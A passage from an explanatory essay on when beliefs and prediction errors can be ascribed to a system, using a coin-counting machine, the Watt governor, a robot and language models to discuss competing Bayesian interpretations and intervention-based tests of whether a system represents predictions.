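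Machines that pass may have several interpretations. One of Virgo and colleagues' examples counts two kinds of input, which can stand for heads and tails. Its counts fit the belief of an agent learning a coin's unknown bias. They also fit an agent deciding between two coins, one that lands heads 75 percent of the time and one that does so 25 percent of the time. In that case the probability of the first coin is 1/(1 + 3⁻ᵏ), where k is the number of heads minus the number of tails. Coins of 90 and 10 percent work equally well, with 9 in place of 3. Suppose the machine has counted one head and a tail comes next:

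| Interpretation | Belief after one head | Probability of tails | Surprisal of tails (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown bias | Average bias towards heads is 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.10 |
| 75 or 25 percent coin | 0.75 that it is the 75 percent coin | 0.375 | 0.98 |
| 90 or 10 percent coin | 0.90 that it is the 90 percent coin | 0.18 | 1.71 |

The machine does the same thing in every row, but the surprise attributed to it depends on the interpretation. No amount of data about its internal workings would favour one row over another. As with the complete class theorem, a set of beliefs can fit an agent's behaviour without being the agent's own.

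The theory so far covers only exact Bayesian updating by machines that don't act, so it doesn't apply to the governor. Virgo and colleagues expect similar tests to exist for approximate inference and for agents with goals.

### Evidence that a system predicts

A prediction error ascribed to an agent summarises the agent's behaviour. The summary may be accurate and useful, but the error explains a conclusion as a step in the agent's reasoning only if some part of the agent represents the prediction and some part compares it with the input.

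Lifting the governor's arms by hand closes the valve, which shows that the arm angle has effects but not that the governor compares it with anything. A better test changes the prediction while leaving the input and the outside world alone. An engineer can do this to the distance-sensing robot by raising its stored prior mean from 10 to 12, and the errors and the estimate then change as the equations require. The governor's "prediction" changes only if someone alters the load or the steam supply, and either would change the engine's speed even if the governor compared nothing. The interventions on a language model's internal surprise signal are a step towards such a test for trained networks.

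Removing the governor's input provides another kind of evidence. If the gears between the flywheel and the spindle break, the balls sink, the valve opens fully and the engine races. A controller with a model of the engine could detect that the reading had fallen while the valve was opening, much as the repaired robot detected its frozen encoder. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) describes the governor as *being* a model of its environment, from an observer's point of view, without *having* one. Having a model might allow a system to imagine things or consider what would have happened otherwise. The paper proposes that researchers may say that a system has a model if doing so leads to new, testable predictions about the system.

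A system's history can also help decide between interpretations that fit equally well. Virgo and colleagues suggest looking at what a designer intended or what evolution selected for. For a neural network, the nearest equivalent is its training. A language model's output probabilities count as predictions of the next token because training adjusted them to match it. The free energy that observers calculate from the model's raw scores has no such history, because the training objective doesn't determine its value.
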